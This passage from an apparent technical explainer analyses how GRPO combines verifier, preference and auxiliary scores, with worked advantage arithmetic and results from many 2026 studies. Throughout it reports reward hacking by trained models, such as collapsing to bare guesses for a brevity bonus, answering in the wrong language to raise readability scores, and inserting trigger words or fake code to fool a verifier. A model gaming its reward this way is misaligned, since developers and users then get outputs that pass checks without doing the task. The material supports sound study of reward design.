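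*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same cancellation for a length penalty equal to a coefficient times the number of tokens that a model spends rechecking an answer it has already reached. The coefficient cancels out when every answer in a group is correct, but it still matters in groups with both correct and incorrect answers. The paper's experiments show its effect on the whole run. With ordinary GRPO and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a coefficient of 0.0002 gave a 4.0% larger gain in accuracy than 0.0005 and a 4.4% smaller cut in length.

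These groups also raise the preference score's influence above the figures in the pass-rate table. At a pass rate of 95%, every answer passes in 66% of groups of eight, and the preference score's share in those groups is 100%. In a group with one failure, its share is about 27%. Because GRPO scales every group's advantages to the same overall size, each group counts equally, and the preference score's average share is about 75%, compared with 46% for one very large group. At a pass rate of 99%, its average share is 94%.

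Letting the auxiliary score determine the advantage can be useful when the verifier scores every answer the same, because the verifier then provides no training signal. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 competition problems without an answer key. An answer earned +1 if it agreed with the majority of its group and −1 if it didn't. Majority answers also received an adjustment of at most 0.05 either way, based on how the model's uncertainty varied over its reasoning. The adjustment had a weight of 0.1 and could never lift a minority answer above a majority one, but in unanimous groups it determined the whole advantage. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.08 percentage points higher than with the majority reward alone, although the experiment doesn't separate the contribution of the unanimous groups. The same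 cancellation occurs with an auxiliary score made of random numbers, which Gwak and Ritter used as a control.

A group in which every answer fails is more dangerous, because the shared score can only make some wrong answers more likely than others. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a pass/fail bonus for some easy property, such as brevity. If one of four wrong answers earns the bonus, its advantage is +1.73 however small the bonus is, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

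They then trained models on hard mathematics problems with a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on one of two bonuses. The first rewarded answers under 200 tokens. The second simulated a faulty grader by rewarding any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. The table gives the share of problems each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Model | Before training | Correctness only | With brevity bonus | With negative-answer bonus |
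|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% | 48.1% | 20.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 63.4% | 21.3% | 61.6% |

With the brevity bonus, the larger model's answers shrank to an average of nine tokens, leaving only a guess in the required format. With the negative-answer bonus, the smaller model gave negative answers 99.9% of the time, while the larger one was almost unaffected. So a weight that is safe for one model can make another fail. Li and colleagues also tried bonus weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model with the faulty grader. Every weight led to the same collapse, and lower weights only delayed it.

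### Dropping the division or the groups

Some developers, including those of OLMo 3, don't divide by the standard deviation. Omitting this step changes how much each group counts, but not the balance between scores within a group. Ichihara and colleagues' Theorem 3 gives the same correlation as Theorem 1, because dividing every advantage by the same number doesn't change correlations. In the saturated group above, the largest advantage at a weight of 0.2 is now 0.06, while a correct answer in an evenly split group gets about 0.5. The weight again limits the influence of the preference scores, so groups that differ only in those scores contribute little to the batch.

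Without the division, the influence shares across a whole batch return to roughly those in the pass-rate table. At a pass rate of 95%, the preference score's share is about 46% instead of 75%. At 99%, its share is still 80%, so the preference score still comes to dominate, but at a higher pass rate.

Even when advantages are divided by a common scale for the whole batch, a fixed score that makes a correct answer more likely at a low pass rate can make it less likely at a higher one. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the language model Metis-1.6, describes a reward that gave 1 to a correct answer no longer than the median correct answer in its group, 0.5 to a longer correct answer, and 0 to a wrong one. The developers subtracted each group's mean and divided by a batch-wide scale. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and two of those are long. The mean reward is 0.375, and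 a long correct answer is 0.125 above it. If six are correct and three of those are long, the mean is 0.5625 and a long correct answer is 0.0625 below it, so training makes that answer less likely. When half the correct answers are long, the change comes at a pass rate of two thirds, and the developers observed it when their easier groups passed that point. In response, they raised any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero.

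The other option is to discard groups in which all the answers pass or all fail. Chang and colleagues adopted this rule from DAPO, a variant of GRPO, so that correctness would always contribute some of the variation and the penalty coefficient would keep its effect. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) also filters out groups in which every answer reaches the maximum reward. The filter must use only the verifier's score, because a composite reward almost always varies a little within a group, and a filter that removes only groups with identical total rewards would keep the saturated ones.

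In the running example with groups of eight, discarding these groups lowers the preference score's average share at a 95% pass rate from 75% to about 25%. The share stays near 25% even at a 99% pass rate, because every remaining group has at least one failure. Discarding helps less when groups are larger. If 63 of 64 answers pass, the verifier's standard deviation is only 0.12, and the preference score's share is 72%. The failing answer gets a large negative advantage, about −4.2 if its preference score is average, but the differences among the other 63 come almost entirely from the preference score.

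Filtering also takes more computing time. At a pass rate of 95%, a developer has to generate about three groups of eight responses for each one kept, and at 99% about thirteen. The policy stops learning from the shared score on prompts it has mastered, which is a drawback if the score measures something the developer wants on those prompts, such as concise answers.

Chang and colleagues found that DAPO needed 50 training steps to reach an accuracy that took GRPO 250. This is weak evidence that the filter speeds up training, because DAPO also penalises overlong answers, and they attribute much of the speedup to that penalty.

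### Experiments with unequal spreads

Ichihara and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a version that puts the scores on a common scale first. Their method, MO-GRPO, subtracts each score's own group mean, divides by its own group standard deviation, and only then adds the results:

advantage = sum over all scores of (R_i − mean of R_i) / σ_i

Every score now enters the sum with a standard deviation of 1. If the K scores are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, and so an influence share of 1/K. If they are correlated, Theorem 2 gives score i's correlation with the advantage as (1 + Z_i) / √(K + Y), where Z_i is the sum of score i's correlations with the other scores and Y is the sum of all the Z values.

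The first test was a multi-armed bandit, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, here with 50 options and three scores. All three scores rated the same option highest on average, but with random noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. A tenth of the first score was also subtracted from the second to put the two in conflict. Over 5,000 steps with eight choices per update and five random seeds, GRPO learned the two less noisy scores slowly or not at all, with or without the division. MO-GRPO improved all three and found a better policy sooner. The spread that gives a score its influence can therefore be mostly noise. Under GRPO, the third score had little effect even though it was by far the most precise guide to the best option.

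The second test, translation from English into Japanese, combined two equally weighted scores. BLEURT is a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference, and jReadability estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read. Among the Llama model's translations of different sentences, readability had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.23, depending on the type of text, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 for BLEURT. If translations of a single sentence varied by similar amounts, and the scores were independent, readability would have an influence share of 85% to 92%. A developer could easily miss such an imbalance, because the weights were equal and nearly all values of both scores lie between 0 and 1.

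When trained with GRPO, the Llama model sometimes returned a simplified English sentence instead of Japanese. In one example, the English sentence scored 0.99 for Japanese readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The MO-GRPO model answered the same prompt in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

The table shows test-set results for three models of about 3 billion parameters. Each cell gives accuracy, readability, and how often GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's translation to the original model's.

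| Training | Llama 3.2 | Sarashina 2.2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 / 0.67 / – | 0.66 / 0.70 / – | 0.67 / 0.66 / – |
| GRPO | 0.60 / 0.90 / 35.6% | 0.62 / 0.86 / 66.0% | 0.65 / 0.74 / 53.0% |
| GRPO without division | 0.63 / 0.77 / 42.6% | 0.67 / 0.73 / 68.4% | 0.67 / 0.66 / 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 / 0.69 / 68.8% | 0.69 / 0.76 / 76.8% | 0.67 / 0.67 / 88.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models, as expected from the spreads. MO-GRPO lowered neither score in any model. With MO-GRPO, Sarashina reached an accuracy of 0.69, close to the 0.70 it reached with GRPO when BLEURT was the only reward. The judge's verdicts are harder to interpret. It preferred the Qwen model trained with MO-GRPO 88.8% of the time, although neither score had moved by more than 0.01, so its verdicts must have depended on something the two scores don't capture.

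The same shortcut appeared in translation into Chinese, with a different readability score. Before training, 14.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese. Training with GRPO raised this to 68.7%, and GRPO without the division raised it to 70.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty to the readability score for any output in another language. With this penalty, GRPO did nearly as well as MO-GRPO. The share of outputs not in Chinese fell to 1.2% and 0.6% respectively, and the judge preferred the trained models 71.5% and 74.0% of the time.

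In a third test, Ichihara and colleagues combined a preference model with a score from 0 to 1 for staying close to a reference length. The two conflict because the preference model tends to favour long answers. GRPO raised the Qwen model's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81, while its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. Without the division, the imbalance was greater, with scores of 6.24 and 0.34. MO-GRPO ended close to the starting point, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome when two equally important scores conflict, but the training would not have helped a developer who wanted more helpful answers.

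These are small models, and the effect was less consistent in somewhat larger ones. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO improved readability from 0.66 to 0.69 without lowering accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, readability rose from 0.89 to 0.92 while accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.57. MO-GRPO worked even with small groups, although the theorems assume infinitely many answers per prompt. Its accuracy stayed at 0.68 or 0.69 with two, four and six answers. GRPO's accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64 as the groups grew, while its readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87. Ichihara and colleagues used no human raters in any of these tests.

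### What a common scale does not settle

Separate normalisation removes any weight applied to a score beforehand, for the same reason that the weight cancels in a saturated group. To favour one score, the developer has to apply the weights afterwards. With weights of 1 for the verifier and 0.2 for the preference score, the preference score's share is about 4% in every mixed group, whatever the pass rate. In a saturated group, its largest advantage is 0.27 instead of 1.34. It is still the only score with any effect there, so its share of the whole batch grows as more groups become saturated, but far more slowly.

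Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposer*, used such weights to train models that turn digital music files into short programs. They weighted reproducing the notes at 1 and readable code at 0.5, which corresponds to shares of 80% and 20% if the scores are independent. Raising the second weight made the programs more readable and less faithful to the music, so the weight controlled the trade-off in this case. However, *GDPO* (2026), which introduced the normalisation that Kim and colleagues used, reports that changing the weights did not reliably set priorities when one objective was much harder than the other.

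A simpler alternative is to measure each score's spread once, before training, and divide by that fixed number. Ichihara and colleagues tried this for Japanese translation and saw no reward hacking, with results only slightly below MO-GRPO's. They concluded that a sensible scale matters more than normalising within each group. But spreads differ between kinds of text and change during training, so a fixed number can become inaccurate.

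Dividing by the current spread has the opposite fault, since it enlarges whatever variation is left in a score that the policy has almost mastered. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of imbalance in small models trained to call software tools. The correctness score levelled off after 25 to 30 steps and then hardly varied between answers, while the formatting score was still spread out. The paper illustrates the problem with groups of four answers. In one group, only one answer makes progress on a new skill, which puts it 0.03 above the mean on that score, but random variation puts it 0.03 below the mean on a nearly mastered one. Under GRPO the two differences cancel and its advantage is zero, while an answer that was just lucky on the mastered score gets +1.63. In another group, the real signal is large enough for GRPO to rank the answers properly, but normalising each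 score separately inflates random differences from 0.05 to 1.41, nearly as large as the real signal at 1.73, and reverses the order of two answers.

He et al. address this by giving more weight to whichever score still varies most relative to its average. This makes sense if the remaining variation reflects a skill the policy has yet to learn, as formatting did in their experiment. But if the shared score came from a biased preference model, the same rule would make that score dominate training sooner than the pass-rate table shows.

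Giving scores equal influence also does not guarantee equal progress on them. Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on mathematics. The 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 48.1% of problems in four attempts when it trained on correctness alone, but 15.1% with the brevity bonus and 3.3% with the faulty grader. With the brevity bonus, its answers averaged nine tokens. The policy can earn that bonus every time by guessing, while attempting a full solution succeeds only sometimes, so training reinforces guessing faster even when both scores start with equal influence.

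## Why a small score shared by many environments adds up

A preference score that has little effect on any one prompt can still shape the model, because a training run adds together the updates from thousands of prompts. The rewards of different environments may push a trait such as flattery in different directions and partly cancel out, while a score that every environment shares can push it the same way each time, so its effects add up.

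### An illustrative model

Suppose a developer trains a policy on N environments. None of the environments' own rewards are about flattery, but each slightly encourages or discourages it by accident. In one, the flattering answers happen to be more careful, while in another, the opening compliment uses up tokens that the answer needed. Each environment's own reward pushes flattery up or down at random by a typical amount s, and a shared preference score pushes it up by 0.1s in every environment. These numbers are made up for illustration.

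The variances of the accidental pushes add up to N × s², as they would for independent scores, so the typical total is s√N. The shared pushes all have the same sign, so they add up to 0.1sN. The two totals are equal at 100 environments, where √N = 10.

| Environments | Typical total of accidental pushes | Total of shared pushes | Chance that flattery rises overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5s | 2.5s | 69% |
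| 100 | 10s | 10s | 84% |
| 400 | 20s | 40s | 98% |
| 1,600 | 40s | 160s | over 99.9% |

The last column treats the accidental total as normally distributed. More generally, if the shared push in each environment is a fraction f of the typical accidental push, the shared total equals the typical accidental total at 1/f² environments, which is 25 when f is 0.2 and 400 when f is 0.05.

Training usually averages over a batch instead of adding, which divides both totals by N. The shared push then stays at 0.1s, while the typical accidental push falls from s with one environment to 0.05s with 400. Adding environments therefore removes most of the accidental push that might have offset the shared score, without making the shared score stronger.

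The shared score can have a very small influence share, the measure used for single prompts. If the shared score and the environment's own reward are equally closely related to flattery, a tenth of the push corresponds to an influence share of about 1%.

### When the model fails

The calculation assumes that the pushes from the environments' own rewards average zero. Some environments may be designed to penalise the trait, for example with a rubric criterion against empty praise. With 400 environments, an average push of −0.1s would cancel the shared score, and an extra penalty of size s in 40 of them would be enough to produce that average.

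The accidental pushes may also share a bias toward or away from flattery, perhaps because the environments use similar prompts or the same grader. If the pushes of any two environments have a correlation of ρ, then the pushes from N environments cancel only as well as those from N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent environments. With a correlation of just 0.01, 400 environments count as 80, and the typical accidental total rises from 20s to 45s, which is more than the 40s from the shared score. At that correlation, the shared total stays smaller than the typical accidental total however many environments the developer adds.

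Environments also differ in the size of the gradients they produce. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) reports that in a 3-billion-parameter model, code and financial questions produced the largest gradients and mathematics the smallest. If one environment in ten produced gradients five times as large as the others, the totals would be equal at 340 environments instead of 100.

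When a trait lowers task success, the task reward counteracts the shared score. If flattering answers earn 0.1 more from the shared score but are 15 percentage points less likely to pass a verifier with a weight of 1, their expected reward is 0.05 lower, and training makes them rarer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) measure this effect with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing some pattern would get from a perfect verifier. They trained models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that also passed any answer containing a chosen three-token phrase. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, those that were rare at first died out because the answers containing them were usually worse, but those that were frequent at first took over, and accuracy collapsed.

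Those phrases earned the full reward, whereas a shared score with a small weight adds much less, so task rewards should more easily suppress a trait that hurts task performance. The traits most likely to accumulate are those that don't hurt performance on checkable tasks, such as a compliment before a correct proof.

Many developers also penalise drift from the starting model. The penalty's pull grows as the policy moves away, so a trait such as flattery stops rising where that pull equals the push from the reward. This limits how far flattery can rise but doesn't reverse its direction. A weaker version of the effect exists even without a penalty. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, restate a theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues, under which training on a pass/fail reward tends towards the fully successful policy closest to the starting point. If so, verifiers should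 cause little drift in traits that don't affect success, and a shared score would have less accidental drift to overcome.

### What gradient measurements show

Several teams have measured whether different tasks push a model's parameters in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine between two gradients or updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. N mutually perpendicular updates, each of length s, have a combined length of s√N, as the model assumes.

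Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code. Updates from different domains had an average cosine of about 0.00001 under reinforcement learning, compared with 0.1 or more when the model learned from example answers. At first sight, this supports the assumption that environments change the model independently.

Updates can be almost perpendicular and still push a model toward the same trait. If 0.3% of every update's length is in the direction of flattery, this shared part adds only about 0.00001 to the cosine between any two updates, as much as the measured average. Zhu and colleagues' results show that updates with a cosine near zero can still affect the same behaviour. Training on mathematics alone raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%, over half the gain from training on science.

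A weak conflict between two tasks' gradients can add up over a training run if it recurs in most batches, so a consistent sign may matter more than the size of the cosine between them. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) examined preference training of models that both interpret and generate images. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients was negative in 47.5% of 200 batches, about as often as expected by chance. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the cosine averaged only −0.003 but was negative in 79.8% of batches.

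Training on one domain can harm performance on another even when their gradients show almost no overall conflict. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. Its mathematics score reached 66.5 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. When they trained on all four domains together, the cosine similarity between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed near zero across the whole model, but the gradients consistently conflicted in individual parts of the network. Training on the two domains mostly changed different neurons, but the model used many of the same neurons to answer in both. A short return to mathematics training brought the mathematics score back to 66.0.

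Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a preference score in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They used a verifier for mathematics and a preference model for chat, and found that the two gradients often conflicted in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse at mathematics when trained on a mixture with only 10% chat prompts than when trained on mathematics alone. The preference model scored only the chat prompts, so its effect on mathematics came entirely through the shared parameters.

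None of these experiments measured the effect on a single trait across hundreds of environments, so this explanation of how small scores add up remains untested. A developer could test it by computing each environment's average update separately and checking how much each update changes the probability of flattering answers.

### Random and systematic grading errors

The same arithmetic explains why some grading errors do little harm. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error depends on the prompt or on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, so the policy may learn to trigger or avoid it.

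Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the effect of random errors on a pass/fail reward. If a verifier passes a fraction a of wrong answers and fails a fraction b of correct ones, then:

average reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

Subtracting the group mean removes the first term and leaves the true signal multiplied by 1 − a − b. A verifier that passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones leaves 70% of the signal, so the policy still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. Dividing by the standard deviation changes this factor somewhat.

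Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, injected random errors into training on simple programming problems. They reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of answers, which reverses all the advantages in those groups. An 8-billion-parameter model stayed within about 1 point of error-free training when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about 2 points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses. Reversing 10% of answers independently was more damaging, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. They note that these experiments don't model persistent blind spots in a verifier. When they used a 4-billion-parameter language model as the verifier, the best score was only 0.704.

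Random errors can also be harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed. A Qwen model in the same study scored 72.0% with 40% reversed, close to the 75.9% it reached without errors.

Systematic errors can have much larger effects. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a verifier that also passed every answer containing the word "Certainly" led to a plateau, and one that passed every answer containing "python" led to collapse. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% and 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for an accurate verifier. The model rewarded for "Certainly" mostly kept reasoning correctly and added the word at the start, while the one rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code and made up the output.

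The error rate at the start of training doesn't predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted numbers within a certain margin on either side of the right answer caused a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues accepted only the numbers on one side, they halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the trained model did worse. The one-sided error probably pushed the policy consistently towards guessing too high or too low. A verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English had an error rate close to 100% at first but only delayed learning. The policy found ways around the rule, such as switching to Chinese in the case of a Qwen model.

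When a preference model overrates flattery, the error is systematic because it depends on the answer and usually goes in the same direction. Using more prompts and larger groups averages out random errors, but it only makes the estimate of a systematic error more precise.

### What "A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough" tested

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues studied the errors that real graders make instead of injecting artificial ones. They screened 52 language models as rubric graders and used 12 of them to train small models on medical, legal and financial questions. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the trained models.

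Policies trained with the inexpensive grader Gemma 4 26B scored on average 0.01 below those trained with the best grader tested, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Using it cut the estimated cost of grading by 98.8% compared with the three reference models, although nobody trained a policy with those models as graders. A rule that chose even cheaper graders had an average gap of 0.027, but on the full set of medical questions the gap was 0.062, and policies trained with those graders achieved only 46% of the improvement.

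Plesner and colleagues didn't test specifically for biases that a policy could exploit, or classify the errors as random or systematic. Model graders probably make both kinds. The results show that a cheap grader can be nearly as useful as an expensive one, but they don't show that training tolerates a consistent bias.

On hard medical questions, two graders that agreed equally well with the reference models had opposite effects. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored 0.76 on F1, a combined measure of false and missed passes. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score from 0.16 to 0.34 with Gemma as the grader, but lowered it to 0.08 with Qwen. The cause of Qwen's failure is unknown.

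Answers grew longer under every grader in the legal and financial runs, from an average of about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of them. The runs had no effective penalty for drifting from the starting model. Plesner and colleagues can't say how much of the growth was useful detail. Still, a trait would increase this way if all the graders favoured it and nothing in the reward opposed it.

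### Biases that point the same way

The effect of a shared score adds up across environments only if its bias has a consistent direction, as the biases of preference models and model judges do. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that they chose the version of an answer with exaggerated list formatting in 89.5% of comparisons and the wordier version in 60.1%. Model judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Across five such features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a preference model's choice and −0.12 with people's.

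These figures can be used to correct the illustrative model, in which the shared score always favours flattery. If the score favours flattery on 80% of prompts and disfavours it equally strongly on the other 20%, its average push is 0.06s instead of 0.1s. The totals are then equal at about 280 environments. The rewritten answers in this experiment exaggerated each feature, so the preference may be less consistent for the smaller differences between a policy's own answers.

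Developers can reduce a bias by retraining the preference model on pairs in which the exaggerated answer is the rejected one. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, the average gap between how often the models and people favoured the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. In the illustrative model, halving the shared push quadruples the number of environments needed for that push to match the accidental ones, from 100 to 400.

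Some biases are harmless if the developer sets up the comparison well. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Random ordering prevents the policy from exploiting this, because it can't control where its answer appears, but it could still exploit a bias toward length, flattery or formatting.

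### One judge behind many rubrics

Environments can share a reward component even if the developer never adds a general preference score. Suppose 400 environments each have their own rubric, but the same language model applies them all. If that model is more likely to credit a criterion when the answer sounds confident, every environment rewards confidence. The developer would see only 400 separate scores, with no shared weight to lower.

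Some evidence suggests that a judge's general impression affects its scores on individual criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 models as essay graders and measured how strongly each model's scores on different criteria correlated after controlling for essay quality. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Its size depends heavily on the statistical calibration, and the human raters in one comparison group showed a similar effect.

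A precise rubric can leave less room for such impressions. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that with a detailed rubric for exam questions, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and the judges showed no bias towards long answers or models of their own family. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. But nearly all the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, and there is no official answer for a letter or a piece of advice. Low variation between judges also doesn't rule out a bias they all share. The judges in the study graded fixed answers, whereas training moves a policy towards whatever answers the judge will accept.

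Judges seem to share errors when they grade individual criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges on about 5,000 judgments that also had human ratings. On all seven sets of graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with people. The language models' verdicts repeated the most confident errors of Jev, a specialised classifier, 96% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Most judges were also stricter than people, which would not affect the advantages if the strictness were uniform. A shared preference for some kinds of answer would affect them.

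The policy can also share errors with its grader. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Training with such a judge would reinforce those mistakes.

### Why several judges help less than expected

Using different judges for different environments would turn one shared bias into several smaller ones, which might cancel. This works less well if the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human answers to each question. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula used above for environments, the nine judges together provide as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2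 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. A simulation in which the judges erred independently predicted about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, so the solution has to be judges that make different mistakes.

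The errors of more accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 even though the models come from three different companies. Those three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

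In the illustrative model, the shared total was 40s with 400 environments and one judge. Suppose the developer instead uses four judges for 100 environments each, and each judge's bias is equally strong but may point either way. The typical total falls to 20s if the biases are independent, but only to about 33s if their correlation is 0.56. If all four judges favour flattery, as the judges from three companies did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, the total stays at 40s.

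Mixing stronger and weaker judges makes their errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three most accurate judges, so a developer may have to accept slightly lower accuracy to avoid a bias that adds up.

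## Choosing the rule that combines the scores

Even a mixed panel of judges leaves some bias in the preference score, and the rule that combines the scores limits how much harm this bias can do. Ideally, the preference score would rank equally correct answers but never place a wrong answer above a right one. Developers mainly use four rules, and one group of four answers is enough to compare them.

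### Four rules applied to one group

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem, and the two correct ones pass the verifier. The preference model gives the plainly written correct answer 0.2 and the polished correct one 0.6. It gives the plain wrong answer 0.4 and the polished wrong one 0.8. In the formulas below, v is the verifier's score, p is the preference score, and w is the preference score's weight, here 0.2.

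A weighted sum adds the scores, and GRPO then normalises the total:

reward = v + w × p

Separate normalisation, as in MO-GRPO, here applies the weight afterwards:

advantage = (v − mean of v) / σ_v + w × (p − mean of p) / σ_p

A gate counts the preference score only if the answer passes:

reward = v + w × p if v = 1, otherwise 0

A band keeps a preference score for every answer but confines it to a narrow range around the verifier's score. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) introduced this rule in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, as part of a method called HERO:

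reward = 1 − β + 2β × position if v = 1

reward = −α + 2α × position if v = 0

Among answers with the same verifier result, position runs from 0 for the lowest preference score to 1 for the highest. With α and β both at 0.05, correct answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and wrong answers between −0.05 and 0.05. The table gives each answer's advantage.

| Rule | Plain correct | Polished correct | Polished wrong | Plain wrong |
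|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +0.91 | +1.08 | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Separate normalisation | +0.73 | +1.09 | −0.73 | −1.09 |
| Gate | +0.92 | +1.07 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Band | +0.90 | +1.09 | −0.90 | −1.09 |

The results are similar because the preference scores lie between 0 and 1 and have a small weight. If they were ten times as large, at 2, 6, 8 and 4, a weighted sum would give the polished wrong answer an advantage of +0.20 and the plain correct one −0.20, so training would favour the wrong answer. With the gate, both correct answers would still have positive advantages. The results of separate normalisation and the band would not change, because both remove the scores' original scale.

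Only the band guarantees that every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, provided α and β add up to less than 1. With separate normalisation, the ranking depends on the weight. At a weight of 1, the polished wrong answer would get +0.34 and the plain correct one −0.34. A gate can fail if preference scores are negative, since a correct answer with a score below −5 would get a lower reward than a wrong answer, which gets zero. Preference scores have no natural zero point, so a developer who uses a gate should first shift them so that the lowest possible score is zero.

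### The same rules in a saturated group

The rules differ much more when the verifier gives all the answers the same score. The next table uses preference scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and gives the advantage of the highest-scoring answer. The middle column shows the effect of cutting the weight, or the width of the band, to a tenth.

| Rule | All pass | All pass, a tenth of the weight or width | All fail |
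|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +1.34 | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| Separate normalisation | +0.27 | +0.03 | +0.27 |
| Gate | +1.34 | +1.34 | 0 |
| Band | +1.34 | +1.34 | +1.34 |

Normalisation cancels the weight in a weighted sum, as shown earlier, and it also cancels the weight on a gated score or the width of a band. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a run in which, for this reason, lowering the weight on a harmful score could not reduce its effect. The agents earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Changing the coefficient tenfold made no consistent difference to the size of this reward after normalisation, and training collapsed at every setting.

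Separate normalisation preserves the weight, but GDPO, the best-known version, partly undoes this by dividing all the advantages in a batch by their common spread, to keep updates the same size however many scores there are. As more groups become saturated, that spread shrinks and the remaining advantages grow. With groups of eight and a pass rate of 95%, the 0.27 in the table would become about 0.44. If every group in the batch were saturated, it would return to 1.34.

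Separate normalisation also magnifies meaningless differences, as in the example from He and colleagues. If the preference scores in the mixed group were 0.5002, 0.5006, 0.5008 and 0.5004, a weighted sum would give both correct answers almost exactly +1.00, but separate normalisation would still give them +0.73 and +1.09. The band stretches small differences too, though in a mixed group its width limits the effect. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO, that the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. Halving the standard deviation of the rewards therefore quadruples the minimum noise, other things being equal.

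Dividing scores by their spread across a whole batch avoids most of this magnification. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) do this for image generators in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. A tiny score difference between images for one prompt then stays tiny, unless scores across the whole batch have become uniform.

A developer can also combine a gate with separate normalisation. In the example, the preference score would then have a limited effect when every answer passes and none when every answer fails.

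### How different rewards collapse to one advantage

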